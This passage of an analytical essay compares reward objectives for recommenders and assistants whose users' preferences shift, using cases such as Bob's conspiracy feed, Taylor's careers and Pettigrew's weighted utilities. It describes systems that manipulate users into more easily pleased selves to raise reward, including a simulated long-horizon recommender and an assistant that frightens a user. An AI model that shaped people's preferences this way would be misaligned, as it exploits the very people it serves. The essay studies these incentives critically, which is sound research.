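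The inner sum matters when chance is involved. Suppose influenced Bob, if left alone, has only an even chance of becoming natural at each step, and then stays natural. The probability p that he would still be influenced is 1 at the first step, 1/2 at the second and 1/4 at the third. The expected score is 100p − 100(1 − p) for content and −100p + 10(1 − p) for inaction, so content scores higher when p is above about 0.35. The system therefore shows content twice and then stops, although the real Bob, who has just seen two items, is certain to be influenced. This calculation puts both Bobs' points on one scale, which the earlier version did not need to do because a single Bob judged each step and no step affected the scores available at the next.

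### A recommender judged by users of a random feed

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of the idea in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They suggested that a person's natural development is, ideally, how they would develop if they had access to all content and could take it in. Since nobody has data on such a person, they used someone whose feed picks items at random instead.

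The users were simulated, and each user's taste was a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Tastes drifted towards whatever users expected to enjoy more, given what the feed had been showing them. Users chose less erratically when their tastes were near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving them there. The table gives average total scores over 1,000 simulated runs when the researchers used the simulation's true rules.

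| Whose taste scores the items | Myopic recommender | Long-horizon recommender | Long-horizon recommender trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user at each step | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The user after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender drove users into one region of the circle. It scored best by the tastes it had produced, but users of a random feed would have scored its choices below zero. The recommender in the last column was trained to maximise the sum of real-time, initial and counterfactual reward, weighted equally. Its sum is therefore the highest, as expected, and the study does not test counterfactual reward alone. Users' engagement at the time was 30% lower than with the ordinary long-horizon recommender, a drop that the researchers call slight.

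A real company would not know the rules by which its users change, so the researchers also trained a model to infer these rules from what earlier feeds had offered and what users had chosen. Using this model, they estimated that users of a random feed would give the ordinary long-horizon recommender a score of 2.05, when the true score was −1.09. The estimates still ranked it below the recommender trained on all three scores, but a company that looked only at the 2.05 would have missed the problem. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and that real people change in more complicated ways.

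*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) says the DR-MDP work extends the 2022 study from recommenders to alignment in general, and lists Constructive Alignment as the latest step. In Constructive Alignment, Kanwal and Tran use a baseline to limit how far a person may change, whereas the 2022 study used one to evaluate reward.

### What related designs hold fixed

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs may be an example. Their system counts every effect of an action on reward except those that pass through the delicate part. It does this by calculating each action's reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

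In their illustration, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, beside a river. An ordinary system pushes the person in and collects 10. The path-specific system calculates as if the person will stay there whatever the robot does, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way, because it recalculates from the current situation.

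If Bob is influenced at the start, this recalculation means the path-specific system would keep him influenced for all ten steps, just as a myopic one would. The influenced Bob judges the present step, so the system shows him content. At the next step he is still influenced and the calculation begins again from there, so he gets another item. A system using counterfactual reward stops after one item because its baseline always runs from the first step.

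Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study systems that learn what to maximise while they act. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment:

$$P(R \mid h)=\sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here h is the history of actions and observations, and μ is one of the environments the system might be in. The system's observations can change its estimate of which μ is real, but its actions cannot change which R belongs to each μ.

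In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine earns 1. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals a fact. If the child knows that the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

A weaker condition requires only that actions leave the expected reward function unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues show why this is not enough. In their example, a coin toss decides whether a system will play white or black at chess, and the system is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The expected reward function stays the same, because a win for white is still as likely to be rewarded as a win for black. But after the swap the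 system is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the remedy as using the reward function that would have resulted if the system had not acted. For the child, this might be the answer from whichever parent it would have asked by default. The child can no longer rig the result, but it becomes a banker if the default is to ask the mother and a doctor if the default is to ask the father.

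### A judge who may never exist

Bob's second step was a small example of a general difficulty, in which one self judges a step and another lives through it. Suppose Charlie would never have questioned his habits of thought without help, but begins to do so after talking to the chatbot. Counterfactual reward still scores every reply by the standards of the Charlie who never talked to it, so it rewards the chatbot for encouraging the habits he is trying to leave behind. Carroll and colleagues describe this as giving up on improvement beyond what would have happened naturally.

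The judge and the living person can also grow more different over time. Someone who has used an assistant since age twelve may at forty have a career and friends they would not otherwise have had. The judge of their assistant is then a forty-year-old with a different career and different friends. If the middle reading of the original claim fits this objective, the standpoint with authority is a whole alternative life, which may contain no self the person ever was.

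The counterfactual self may still have been manipulated, because the formula removes only this system's influence. If a rival company's feed would have made Bob a conspiracy theorist anyway, the formula evaluates reward using influenced Bob's preferences, and the system shows him content.

### Derek and the clickbait reader again

If a person would have stayed the same without the system, counterfactual reward evaluates every step using their initial preferences, so it is identical to initial reward and has the same faults. Derek would have gone on dreaming of poetry, so his dreaming self judges all ten steps and the assistant makes him an unhappy poet. The reader of the news feed would have kept trusting it, and her trusting self prefers clickbait to ordinary news, so the system shows her clickbait at every step.

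The system gains nothing by changing its judge in either case. The change is a side effect of what the judge wants, and nothing in the formula discourages it. Carroll and colleagues give an extreme example, an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. Random behaviour could still change people systematically, even though the objective takes no account of them.

Farquhar and colleagues recognise that their design has this limit. They call a delicate part of the world stable if side effects are unlikely to harm it, and their method is safe only where this holds. They tested the method on a simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. It slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Some drift occurred even when the system chose articles at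 random.

### Which world is "without the system"?

In Bob's world, inaction is one of the two actions, but a real feed has to show something. According to Carroll and colleagues, researchers who measure the effects of social media most often compare a feed with a chronological one, but some compare it with random recommendations, another recommender or having no platform.

These comparisons can produce opposite judges. Suppose that 60% of the posts from accounts Bob follows are conspiracy content, but only 5% of all posts on the platform are. As before, each post determines his state at the next step, and he gives any non-conspiracy post the same score as inaction. The table shows the expected scores for each step after the first.

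| Baseline | Chance that the judge is influenced Bob | Score for conspiracy content | Score for another post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed of accounts he follows | 60% | 20 | −56 |
| Random feed of the whole platform | 5% | −90 | 4.5 |
| No platform | 0% | −100 | 10 |

The system shows Bob conspiracy content with a chronological baseline but not with either of the other baselines. Bob and the system are the same in every row.

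Even a chronological feed does not show what the world would be like without ranking algorithms. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the posts available to everyone. If a platform switches off ranking for Bob alone, he still reads posts by people who learned to write for the algorithm.

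Someone has to choose the baseline, and governments may do so indirectly. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) discusses a move by Australia's government to make chronological feeds the default. Where they are the default, "inaction" most obviously means showing a chronological feed.

Asking users would not settle which baseline to use either. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. This may be because people who like algorithmic feeds use social media more. But if heavy use creates the preference, a vote among users would let the feed influence the choice of its own baseline.

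### Forbidding influence altogether

A stricter objective allows only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been. Carroll and colleagues call it constrained real-time reward. It maximises real-time reward subject to one constraint on the policy π:

$$P(\xi^{\theta}\mid\pi)=P(\xi^{\theta}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

The symbol ξ<sup>θ</sup> stands for the sequence of cognitive states the person passes through. The constraint requires every possible sequence to be exactly as likely as it is under inaction. This removes the incentive to create easily pleased selves. It also avoids the problem of the absent judge, because the person who scores each step is the one living through it.

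The constraint protects both Derek and the clickbait reader. The assistant leaves Derek alone, and the feed shows the reader ordinary news. If Bob starts out influenced, the system may not show him even the one item that counterfactual reward allowed. But in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, this objective recommends only inaction.

Taken literally, the constraint would forbid much more. A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. If an assistant tells Alice that her train is late, that changes her beliefs and perhaps her mood, and either change may affect how she evaluates its next suggestion. The constraint also forbids welcome changes, so Charlie's chatbot would have to leave him thinking just as he would have without therapy. A designer can relax the constraint by allowing some influence, as Kanwal and Tran do with their budget, but then has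 to decide how much and what kind.

### Is an imperfect baseline good enough?

Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, but they still find it useful for analysing influence. They argue that designers should be especially cautious where it is especially hard to define. A defender of counterfactual reward can also argue that even if a badly chosen baseline produces a bad judge, the system cannot make that judge any worse. The Bob who reads a chronological feed is only as credulous as the posts he follows would have made him. Under real-time or final reward, the judge becomes less reliable as the system improves, because a more capable system is better at producing whichever self is easiest to please.

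This is a good reason to prefer counterfactual reward to those two objectives when the main danger is that the system will manipulate its judge. It does not help Derek, because his assistant makes him unhappy without manipulating its judge. It also gives no reason to prefer counterfactual reward to initial reward, which already has a judge that the system cannot alter and needs no baseline. Counterfactual reward's advantage over initial reward is that its judge can grow, which is useful only if the designer can predict how people would have developed.

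Such predictions are possible to some extent. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot measure the effects their method relies on, because those effects depend on what would have happened to the same person under the same chance events. Counterfactual reward needs only the probability of each cognitive state, which a company could estimate from a control group it left alone. This is easy over an afternoon, but people change so little in that time that initial reward would usually give the same answer. To learn how people develop over ten years, the company would have to leave the group alone for ten years. Even then, if Clementson is right, its members would still be reading what everyone else had learned to post.

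## Requiring every self to agree: the stuck career-changer

Under each of the five objectives, at least one self could complain that the system had ignored its evaluation. A designer could instead let every self judge, and have the system depart from inaction only where none of them objects. Carroll and colleagues propose an objective of this kind. It starts from the expected total that a person in cognitive state θ would give to everything the system does under a policy π:

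$$EU_\theta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

A policy is unambiguously desirable if EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for every reachable θ. This means that no self the person could become prefers inaction to the policy by its own scores. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is individually rational if no party would do better by walking away.

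Inaction always passes this test, so a system could pass and still be useless. Carroll and colleagues therefore also require the system to choose a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. They call the combined objective ParetoUD.

### Taylor's two careers

Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An assistant has one step, in which it can encourage either career or do nothing. Stuck Taylor would be equally happy with either career. Taylor the cook would prefer cooking, and Taylor the teacher would prefer teaching, but all three selves rank staying stuck last. The table gives illustrative scores.

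| | Staying stuck | Cooking | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Taylor the cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Taylor the teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The case is normatively ambiguous, because no option is best for both the cook and the teacher. Both careers still pass the test, so the efficiency requirement rules out leaving Taylor stuck. A ban on all influence would have ruled out both careers.

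ParetoUD does not choose between cooking and teaching, and it would also allow the assistant to toss a coin. Carroll and colleagues let the system break such ties arbitrarily, and suggest that future work could look for ways to share the gains fairly among the selves. Some ways, such as making the gains equal, would require a common scale for all the selves' scores.

ParetoUD needs no such scale. If we multiply all the cook's scores by a thousand, or subtract 50 from each, the same policies pass, whereas these changes can make real-time reward favour a different policy. In one case, real-time reward also favoured influence that both selves rejected, which ParetoUD rules out by definition. A system also gains nothing under ParetoUD by creating selves who are easy to please, because each self has one veto however high its scores are and however long it exists.

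### Where only inaction passes

Suppose Bob's feed shows him conspiracy content at n of the ten steps. Natural Bob's total is 100 − 110n, and influenced Bob's is 200n − 1,000. Natural Bob is worse off than under inaction whenever n is above zero, so only inaction passes. The result would be the same even if natural Bob scored the content at 9.9, just below the 10 he gives inaction, and influenced Bob scored it at a million.

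The result is the same if Bob starts out influenced. Optimising counterfactual reward would then mean showing him one item, because influenced Bob judges the first step. Under ParetoUD, natural Bob also judges that step and objects to it.

Derek's assistant also has to do nothing, because Derek the poet would object to any encouragement. But if the assistant does nothing, Derek never becomes a poet, so the self whose veto decides the matter never exists. The dreamer gets 0, although he would have given ten steps of encouragement a total of 100. Carroll and colleagues still consider inaction the desirable result here, as they do for Bob. The veto does protect the poet, since without it the assistant would create him and make him unhappy.

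### The self that inaction suits

Under ParetoUD, it makes no difference when a self exists. If the first and last selves exchanged reward functions, the same policies would pass. ParetoUD therefore seems to be a counterexample to the strong reading of the original claim, that no rule can combine all the selves' evaluations without favouring some because of when they exist. A defender of the strong reading would have to argue that neutrality requires more than passing the same policies after such an exchange.

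There is a good case that requiring every self to agree favours natural Bob, because any self can veto a departure from inaction but none can veto inaction itself. Permanent inaction gives natural Bob exactly what he wants, and influenced Bob can do nothing about it.

Suppose instead that Bob's platform shows him conspiracy content by default, and that the system can only remove items. Both Bobs score the content and its absence as before.

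| If the system does nothing | Who vetoes any change | Result under ParetoUD |
|---|---|---|
| Bob sees no conspiracy content | Natural Bob | He never sees any |
| Bob sees conspiracy content at every step | Influenced Bob | He sees it at every step |

The two Bobs want the same things in both rows, but the default determines which of them gets his way. Pettigrew lists status quo bias, an unreasoned preference for leaving things as they are, among the irrational habits we should imagine removing before we ask people whether they approve of a nudge. ParetoUD does not remove this bias from the decision, because it gives the status quo an advantage whatever the selves think.

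### One more self, one more veto

Suppose Taylor's assistant could also praise indecision so skilfully that Taylor came to love drifting. This drifting Taylor would give 10 to staying stuck and 0 to either career. The assistant doesn't plan to do this, but because it could, the drifter is reachable. Neither career passes any more, even though stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher all still want the change.

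The drifter's veto would still count even if the chance of producing the drifter were one in a million. A more persuasive assistant can produce more possible selves of Taylor, any of which could object, so it may have to leave Taylor stuck where a less persuasive one could help.

The designer could exclude selves that only manipulation would produce, but then someone has to define manipulation. Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD partly to avoid specifying which influence is legitimate.

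The system could instead consult only the selves who would exist if it went ahead. This would remove the drifter's veto, but it could let a system secure agreement by changing the person. Carroll and colleagues see a similar danger in a 2013 proposal by Parkes and Procaccia for collective decisions by people whose preferences change. Under that proposal, the best policy may begin with actions that everyone dislikes, if these bring people's later preferences into agreement. Consulting every reachable self guards against this, because changing someone does not remove the earlier self's veto.

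### Approval before and after

Pettigrew discusses a test that requires fewer selves to agree. The person must approve of a nudge beforehand as well as afterwards, whereas Thaler and Sunstein asked only for the later approval. A government may therefore no longer nudge someone into adopting a child if they want to stay childless. The government has to work out what the person would say at each time, but it doesn't have to ask them, which might spoil the nudge.

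Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as generalising this test from a single nudge to a whole policy. If the test were applied to encouraging Taylor to cook, stuck Taylor and the cook would have a say, but the drifter would not.

The test can also take account of an objection that a DR-MDP leaves out, which is that some people would rather make their own mistakes. Pettigrew would ask people whether they are glad that someone nudged them, as well as whether they are glad of the choice.

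This matters in another example from Carroll and colleagues. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than his target. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. His original self scores two units at 0 and one unit at −1. His anxious self scores two units at −5 and would score one unit at −6, because the anxiety lowers both scores equally. Every self therefore prefers the result to inaction, so ParetoUD lets the assistant frighten him. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess. If asked, the man might well say he was not glad that the assistant had frightened him.

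Even so, Pettigrew rejects the simple before-and-after test because of a case he calls Unhappy Parent.

| | Value of a childless life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

The person prefers parenthood at every point, so the nudge to adopt passes the test, and it would also pass under ParetoUD. But adopting leaves the person with a life they value at 12, when they could have had one they valued at 120, though with slight regret. Pettigrew concludes that the nudge is illegitimate.

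This conclusion assumes that the 12 and the 120 are on the same scale. If they are not, we can multiply the parent's scores by 20, giving 160 and 240, and the apparent unhappiness disappears without any change in what the parent prefers. Someone who refuses all comparisons between selves therefore cannot say what is wrong with the nudge. This is a serious problem for this position, since it seems possible for a person to be far more miserable in one year than in another.

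Pettigrew accepts such comparisons between selves. His final test still requires the person to approve both before and after, but they must judge by a weighted average of the values of all their selves. Only the simpler test, which he rejects, avoids putting those values on a common scale.

### Choices that never conflict

Economists face a related problem when people choose inconsistently. They usually take a person's choice of x over y as a sign that x is better for that person, but some people choose y instead at a different time or when the options come in a different order. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose ranking x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available:

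$$xP^*y \iff y\notin C(X,d)\ \text{for every } (X,d)\ \text{with } x,y\in X$$

Here X is the set of options, d is a circumstance such as the time of the choice, and C(X, d) contains the options the person would be willing to choose.

Suppose Alice chooses a salad over a burger for dinner when asked in the morning, but chooses the burger in the evening. If every self must agree, neither meal ranks above the other. One could trust the morning choice because she is further from temptation, or the evening choice because she can better appreciate the burger. Bernheim and Rangel argue that the choices alone cannot settle which to trust. But if Alice would never pay double for a burger she could have at the normal price, the cheaper burger ranks higher, so her assistant should at least not overcharge her.

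The criterion never ranks options in a circle. If a ranked above b, b above c and c above a, Alice could choose nothing from a menu of all three, because each would rank below another option on the menu. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no criterion can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice. If another criterion puts x above y and theirs does not, the person would choose y in at least one situation where x is available.

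Unlike ParetoUD, this criterion has no default option. If the Bobs want different feeds, neither feed ranks above the other, and the designer gets no recommendation. So requiring agreement does not in itself favour the status quo. ParetoUD does so because it compares every option with inaction. The same bias returns if the designer treats the lack of a ranking as a reason to leave things alone.

The criterion often gives no ranking. Bernheim and Rangel apply it to people who give extra weight to the present. Suppose someone values a reward on any later day at 95% of the same reward today, but is otherwise almost perfectly patient. By their formula, a reward three days away ranks above an immediate one only if it is at least about 17% more valuable. A reward a year away must be over a hundred million times more valuable. This is because some way of spreading the decision over many days would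 lead the person to take the immediate reward, and one such case is enough to prevent a ranking. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement saving.

They allow analysts to get more guidance by excluding some choices, such as those people make when confused or manipulated. If a designer excluded every choice Bob makes while influenced, the ordinary feed would rank above the conspiracy feed. But doing so already settles the dispute in natural Bob's favour.

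### When no change has everyone's approval

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that ParetoUD will often allow only inaction. They reply that if no action is unambiguously good, the designer should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system. This is a good answer for Bob's conspiracy feed, but it is less convincing for therapy, where much of the purpose is to change people. If Charlie's present self endorses his unhealthy habits of thought, that self may veto the treatment that would help him question them.

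Leaving Charlie alone also shapes him. Pettigrew points out that many of our goals come from family, friends, the media and society, so none of us forms them entirely alone. Vetoes held by earlier selves can also become a burden. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that systems which hold users to their historical preferences fit worse as the world changes. Under ParetoUD, an assistant that someone started using at twenty would still need that younger self's approval thirty years later.

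A defender can admit that inaction shapes people and still have a reason to treat it differently from intervention. When Pettigrew asks why a government should not nudge people towards goals they have not chosen, he objects to letting an actor with so much power over people's lives shape what they want. He does not argue that people must choose all their goals themselves, without outside influence. A company whose assistant talks to millions of people every day may have comparable power, so a bias against its interventions could be a sensible limit on that power, even if the bias is not neutral between selves. Kanwal and Tran similarly argue for stricter requirements on systems that persist, personalise or exert great influence than on those whose influence is small and brief.

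This defence works only if inaction reduces the company's power. A company that switches off its recommender and gives Bob a chronological feed still decides what he sees first. If that feed is full of conspiracy content, influenced Bob can veto any attempt to change it.

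## Averaging the selves: Pettigrew's weighted utilities

Under a veto, a self's objection counts the same however weak it is. If the designer instead averages the selves' scores, a large gain for one self can make up for a small loss to another, so influenced Bob alone can no longer block every change to his feed. Pettigrew, whose test for nudges relies on such an average, develops the idea at length in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. The book is the fullest case that the values of a person's selves can be combined into one standard.

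One of its main examples is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer. She now values the police career at 3 and the conservation career at 5, because police work would leave her little room to direct herself. But people's values often adapt to their jobs. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and will then value the police career at 10 and the conservation career at 1. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay as they are.

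Suppose Aneri gives her present self a weight of α and her future self a weight of 1 − α, and ignores her past selves. The police career is then worth 3α + 10(1 − α). The conservation career is worth 5 whatever α is, because both selves value it at 5 if she chooses it. She should therefore join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71. Pettigrew thinks neither self should decide alone. If the present self did, Aneri could give up her present values only when doing so served them, and if the future self did, she would have to adopt any values that were easier to satisfy.

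### What goes into the average

Pettigrew regards a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the group until the next self takes over. The group could combine its members' rankings of the options, their expected utilities, or the beliefs and utilities that determine those expected utilities.

Rankings leave out how strongly each member prefers one option to another. In one of Pettigrew's examples, two groups of three voters have the same rankings, with two voters in each group preferring option a and one preferring b. The average utilities are 7 for a and 3 for b in the first group, but 4 for a and 6 for b in the second, because the voter who prefers b there does so far more strongly than the other two prefer a.

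Expected utilities include this information, but they can hide a disagreement. Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a modern political drama. Maura would value the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75% sure it is the biography. Noni's utilities are the other way round, and she is 75% sure it is the drama. Each therefore expects a utility of 1 from going and 0 from staying at home. But the average of their utilities for going is −1 whichever film it is. They agree only because they have opposite beliefs about the film, so Pettigrew prefers to combine beliefs and utilities separately.

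For the selves of one person, he thinks the present self's beliefs are enough. A rational person has already taken account of any evidence about what they used to believe or will come to believe. All the selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can complain if the present self makes its best estimate. They have no such common aim in what they value, and a later self could complain if the present one consulted only its own wishes. The value of an option a is therefore

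$$V(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\sum_{i}\alpha_{s,i}\,U_{s,i}(a)$$

Here s is a way things might go, including how the person's values would develop, and P(s | a) is how likely the present self thinks s would be if it chose a. U<sub>s,i</sub>(a) is the utility that the self at time i would assign to that course of events, and α<sub>s,i</sub> is that self's weight. The weights in each s add up to 1.

Carroll and colleagues, summarising Pettigrew's work on nudges, call the utilities in the formula local utilities. A local utility represents what a self values at its own time, before that self gives any weight to other selves. Combining the local utilities gives a global utility, which the person should use to decide.

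The answer can depend on how finely someone describes the possibilities. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. Now and at two later times, he would value being her parent at 2 and not being her parent at 1. But his feelings about having an introverted or an extroverted daughter would change as he learned which she was likely to be. Once he divides the possibilities by her temperament and by what he would learn, the value of adopting drops to 0, so under the rule he should not adopt. He responds that the description must include everything that any of the selves cares about. This settles which calculation to use, but it means that following the rule can require rejecting an option that every self, given its beliefs at the time, would prefer.

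### Why an average

There are many other ways to combine two sets of utilities. Pettigrew defends weighted averages with what he calls the Principle of Minimal Mutilation, the idea that a compromise should distort the members' values as little as possible. If a compromise is not a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every member's values.

We can plot each Bob's scores for one step of inaction and one of conspiracy content as a point on a plane, (10, −100) for natural Bob and (−100, 100) for influenced Bob. The weighted averages of their scores form the straight line between the two points. An assistant that scored both options at 0 would be off the line. Moving to the nearest point on it, about −35 for inaction and −19 for content, would bring the assistant's scores closer to both Bobs' scores.

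But natural Bob might well prefer the assistant to keep its original scores. With both options at 0 it has no preference, whereas with scores of −35 and −19 it shows him the content. The new scores are closer to his own but worse for him. The argument therefore supports averages as faithful summaries of what the selves value, but it doesn't show that each self has reason to accept the resulting decision. A defender can reply that the average is meant to represent the whole person and doesn't need every self's consent. The economist John Harsanyi gave a separate and better-known argument for weighted sums, which starts from agreement about gambles.

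### Putting two selves on one scale

An average of the selves' utilities means little if they are measured on different scales. Pettigrew compares this to calculating the Earth's mean temperature from northern readings in Celsius and southern ones in Fahrenheit. The philosopher R. A. Briggs raised this problem for the selves of one person.

Pettigrew begins his defence by arguing that strength of desire is a real feature of people's minds. Someone who wants a thing more is more disappointed not to get it and will take bigger risks for it. We can therefore measure the strength of a person's desires by the gambles they would accept. We first assign numbers to their worst and best outcomes, such as 0 and 100. If they are indifferent between a career and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the career has a utility of 70. Because the two starting numbers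 are arbitrary, this method gives each self its own scale but doesn't tell us how to compare one self's scale with another's.

The simplest way to put the selves' utilities on a common scale is to score each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. Pettigrew rejects this zero-one rule. His example is Michael, who keeps imagining more and more horrible fates. Each new fate becomes the outcome scored 0, so the score of a lemon ice cream keeps rising even though Michael doesn't like it any more than before.

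Harsanyi suggested that one person could imagine being each of several others and compare their situations. Aneri might imagine being her later self in the same way. But the later self is often hardest to imagine in the cases that matter most, and L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* that some experiences produce a later self that one cannot imagine beforehand.

Pettigrew also considers looking for things whose value does not change. Aneri will presumably like chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much after joining the police as before. But a day with ice cream is also a day in a career, and her later self values that career differently. The difference that the flavour makes to an otherwise identical life does stay the same, so it can serve as a common unit, but it does not give the two scales a common zero. He argues that a closely related method, which he calls the Matching Intervals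 Solution, does work.

The missing zero matters because Aneri's choice determines which selves exist. If we subtract 6 from both of the police officer's scores, the officer values her career at 4 and conservation at −5, and still prefers her career by the same amount. But the police career is now worth less than 5 at every α, so Aneri should choose conservation. If the same selves judged every option, subtracting 6 would lower all the averages equally, and Aneri's choice would stay the same.

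A designer might be able to find a common unit for comparing the two Bobs' preferences. Suppose both dislike a minute of advertising equally. If natural Bob would sit through thirty minutes of it to avoid one conspiracy item, and influenced Bob would sit through only twenty to see one, natural Bob's preference is stronger. But the assumption of equal dislike is doubtful, because a man who has come to distrust large companies may also have come to hate their adverts. Carroll and colleagues point out that even if comparisons between selves make sense, a designer would still need methods that learn people's reward functions accurately enough to make them.

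### How much each self should count

Pettigrew thinks rationality leaves people almost free to choose their weights. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) describes further considerations that Pettigrew thinks make some choices more reasonable than others. People should usually give more weight to selves that resemble their present one and are closely connected to it by memory and shared values. They should also give some weight to a past self if they are now justly benefiting from its sacrifices. Derek's assistant could not rely on this second consideration, because Derek only dreamed of poetry and gave up nothing for it.

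Pettigrew thinks the present self has a duty to consider later selves, because its decisions affect them, but may give its own values somewhat more weight, so these weights are not meant to be neutral. This is easier to accept when people decide for themselves than when an assistant decides for them. The assistant is not one of Bob's selves, so none of the values it weighs are its own. If it uses the weights of whichever Bob is present, natural Bob and influenced Bob will give it different instructions.

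Burri objects that the theory therefore gives little guidance. In one example, Fernando can join a pension scheme that will give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants this now but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew favours the charity because Fernando is more closely connected to his present self. Burri imagines Fernanda, who now wants the portraits but will later prefer the charity. By the same argument, she should choose the portraits, although it seems reasonable for her to give more weight to her later and better values. The theory can allow this only because it can allow almost any weights. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

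Someone deciding about their own pension can live with this freedom, but a designer has to put numbers into a program. Carroll and colleagues point out that even reasonable weights may lead to inconsistent plans if the system reassesses them at every decision. Suppose Fernando can cancel the scheme, and he always gives a weight of 0.7 to the self who is deciding and 0.3 to the other. Each self values its favoured use of the money at 10 and the other use at 0. Today the charity scores 7 and the portraits score 3, so he joins. When he retires, the scores are reversed, so he cancels. If joining and cancelling each carry a fee, he pays both and ends up outside the scheme, as he was before he joined.

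Arif Ahmed had raised a similar objection to Parfit's view that people may care less about selves to whom they are less connected. Pettigrew replies that being open to exploitation does not make someone irrational. After all, each Fernando paid for something he wanted. An assistant could avoid the problem by fixing the weights at the start and keeping to them, and Carroll and colleagues note that an assistant can commit to a plan more credibly than a person can, provided nobody switches it off. But somebody must choose those weights. If the first Fernando does, the assistant follows a milder form of initial reward, in which he alone decides how much each self counts.

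Paul objects that if becoming a parent changes people in ways they cannot imagine beforehand, they can't enter their later utilities into the formula. Carroll and colleagues, who report that Paul reviewed the book and was unconvinced, sketch how a company could get around this by learning the reward functions of many people in different cognitive states and using those of existing parents to predict how a new parent would judge. This works only if different people can share a cognitive state, at least in the respects that affect their evaluations. It would also not satisfy Paul, who thinks that people give up some of their authenticity when they rely on such data to decide.

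### Equal weights for both Bobs

An assistant that wanted to favour neither Bob could give them equal weights. Neither Pettigrew nor Carroll and colleagues try this on Bob's case, so the calculations from here on are our own. The horizon is ten steps, and the system shows conspiracy content at k of them. As under ParetoUD, both Bobs judge every step, whether or not they ever exist. Natural Bob's total and influenced Bob's total add up to

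$$(100-110k)+(200k-1000)=-90(10-k)$$

The sum is −900 if the system never shows content and 0 if it always does, so constant influence ranks higher. It does so only because influenced Bob's scores are further apart than natural Bob's. Influenced Bob prefers content to inaction by 200 points per step, while natural Bob prefers inaction to content by 110.

We can remove this advantage with the zero-one rule, despite Pettigrew's doubts about it. Natural Bob's total ranges from −1,000 to 100, and influenced Bob's from −1,000 to 1,000. If we give each Bob's worst total 0 and his best 1, natural Bob's score becomes (10 − k)/10 and influenced Bob's becomes k/10. Their sum is

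$$\frac{10-k}{10}+\frac{k}{10}=1$$

for every k. All eleven values of k tie, so the rule treats both Bobs equally but gives the designer no advice.

The tie is also easy to break by accident. Suppose the system could show a third kind of item, which natural Bob scores at −320 and influenced Bob at −50. No sensible system would show it, but it becomes natural Bob's worst outcome, so his rescaled score for conspiracy content rises from 0 to two thirds. Each step of conspiracy content now gets a combined score of 1.67, compared with 1 for each step of inaction, so constant influence wins again. Michael's nightmares affected the score of his ice cream in the same way.

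Maximising an average can also leave one self with nothing, so a designer may prefer to make the worse-off self as well off as possible. The designer could also minimise the largest regret, where a self's regret is the gap between what it gets and the best it could have got. The table shows how many steps of content are best under each rule.

| Rule | With the original scores | With each Bob's scores rescaled to 0–1 |
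|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 10 | Any number |
| Best result for the worse-off self | 4 | 5 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 7 | 5 |

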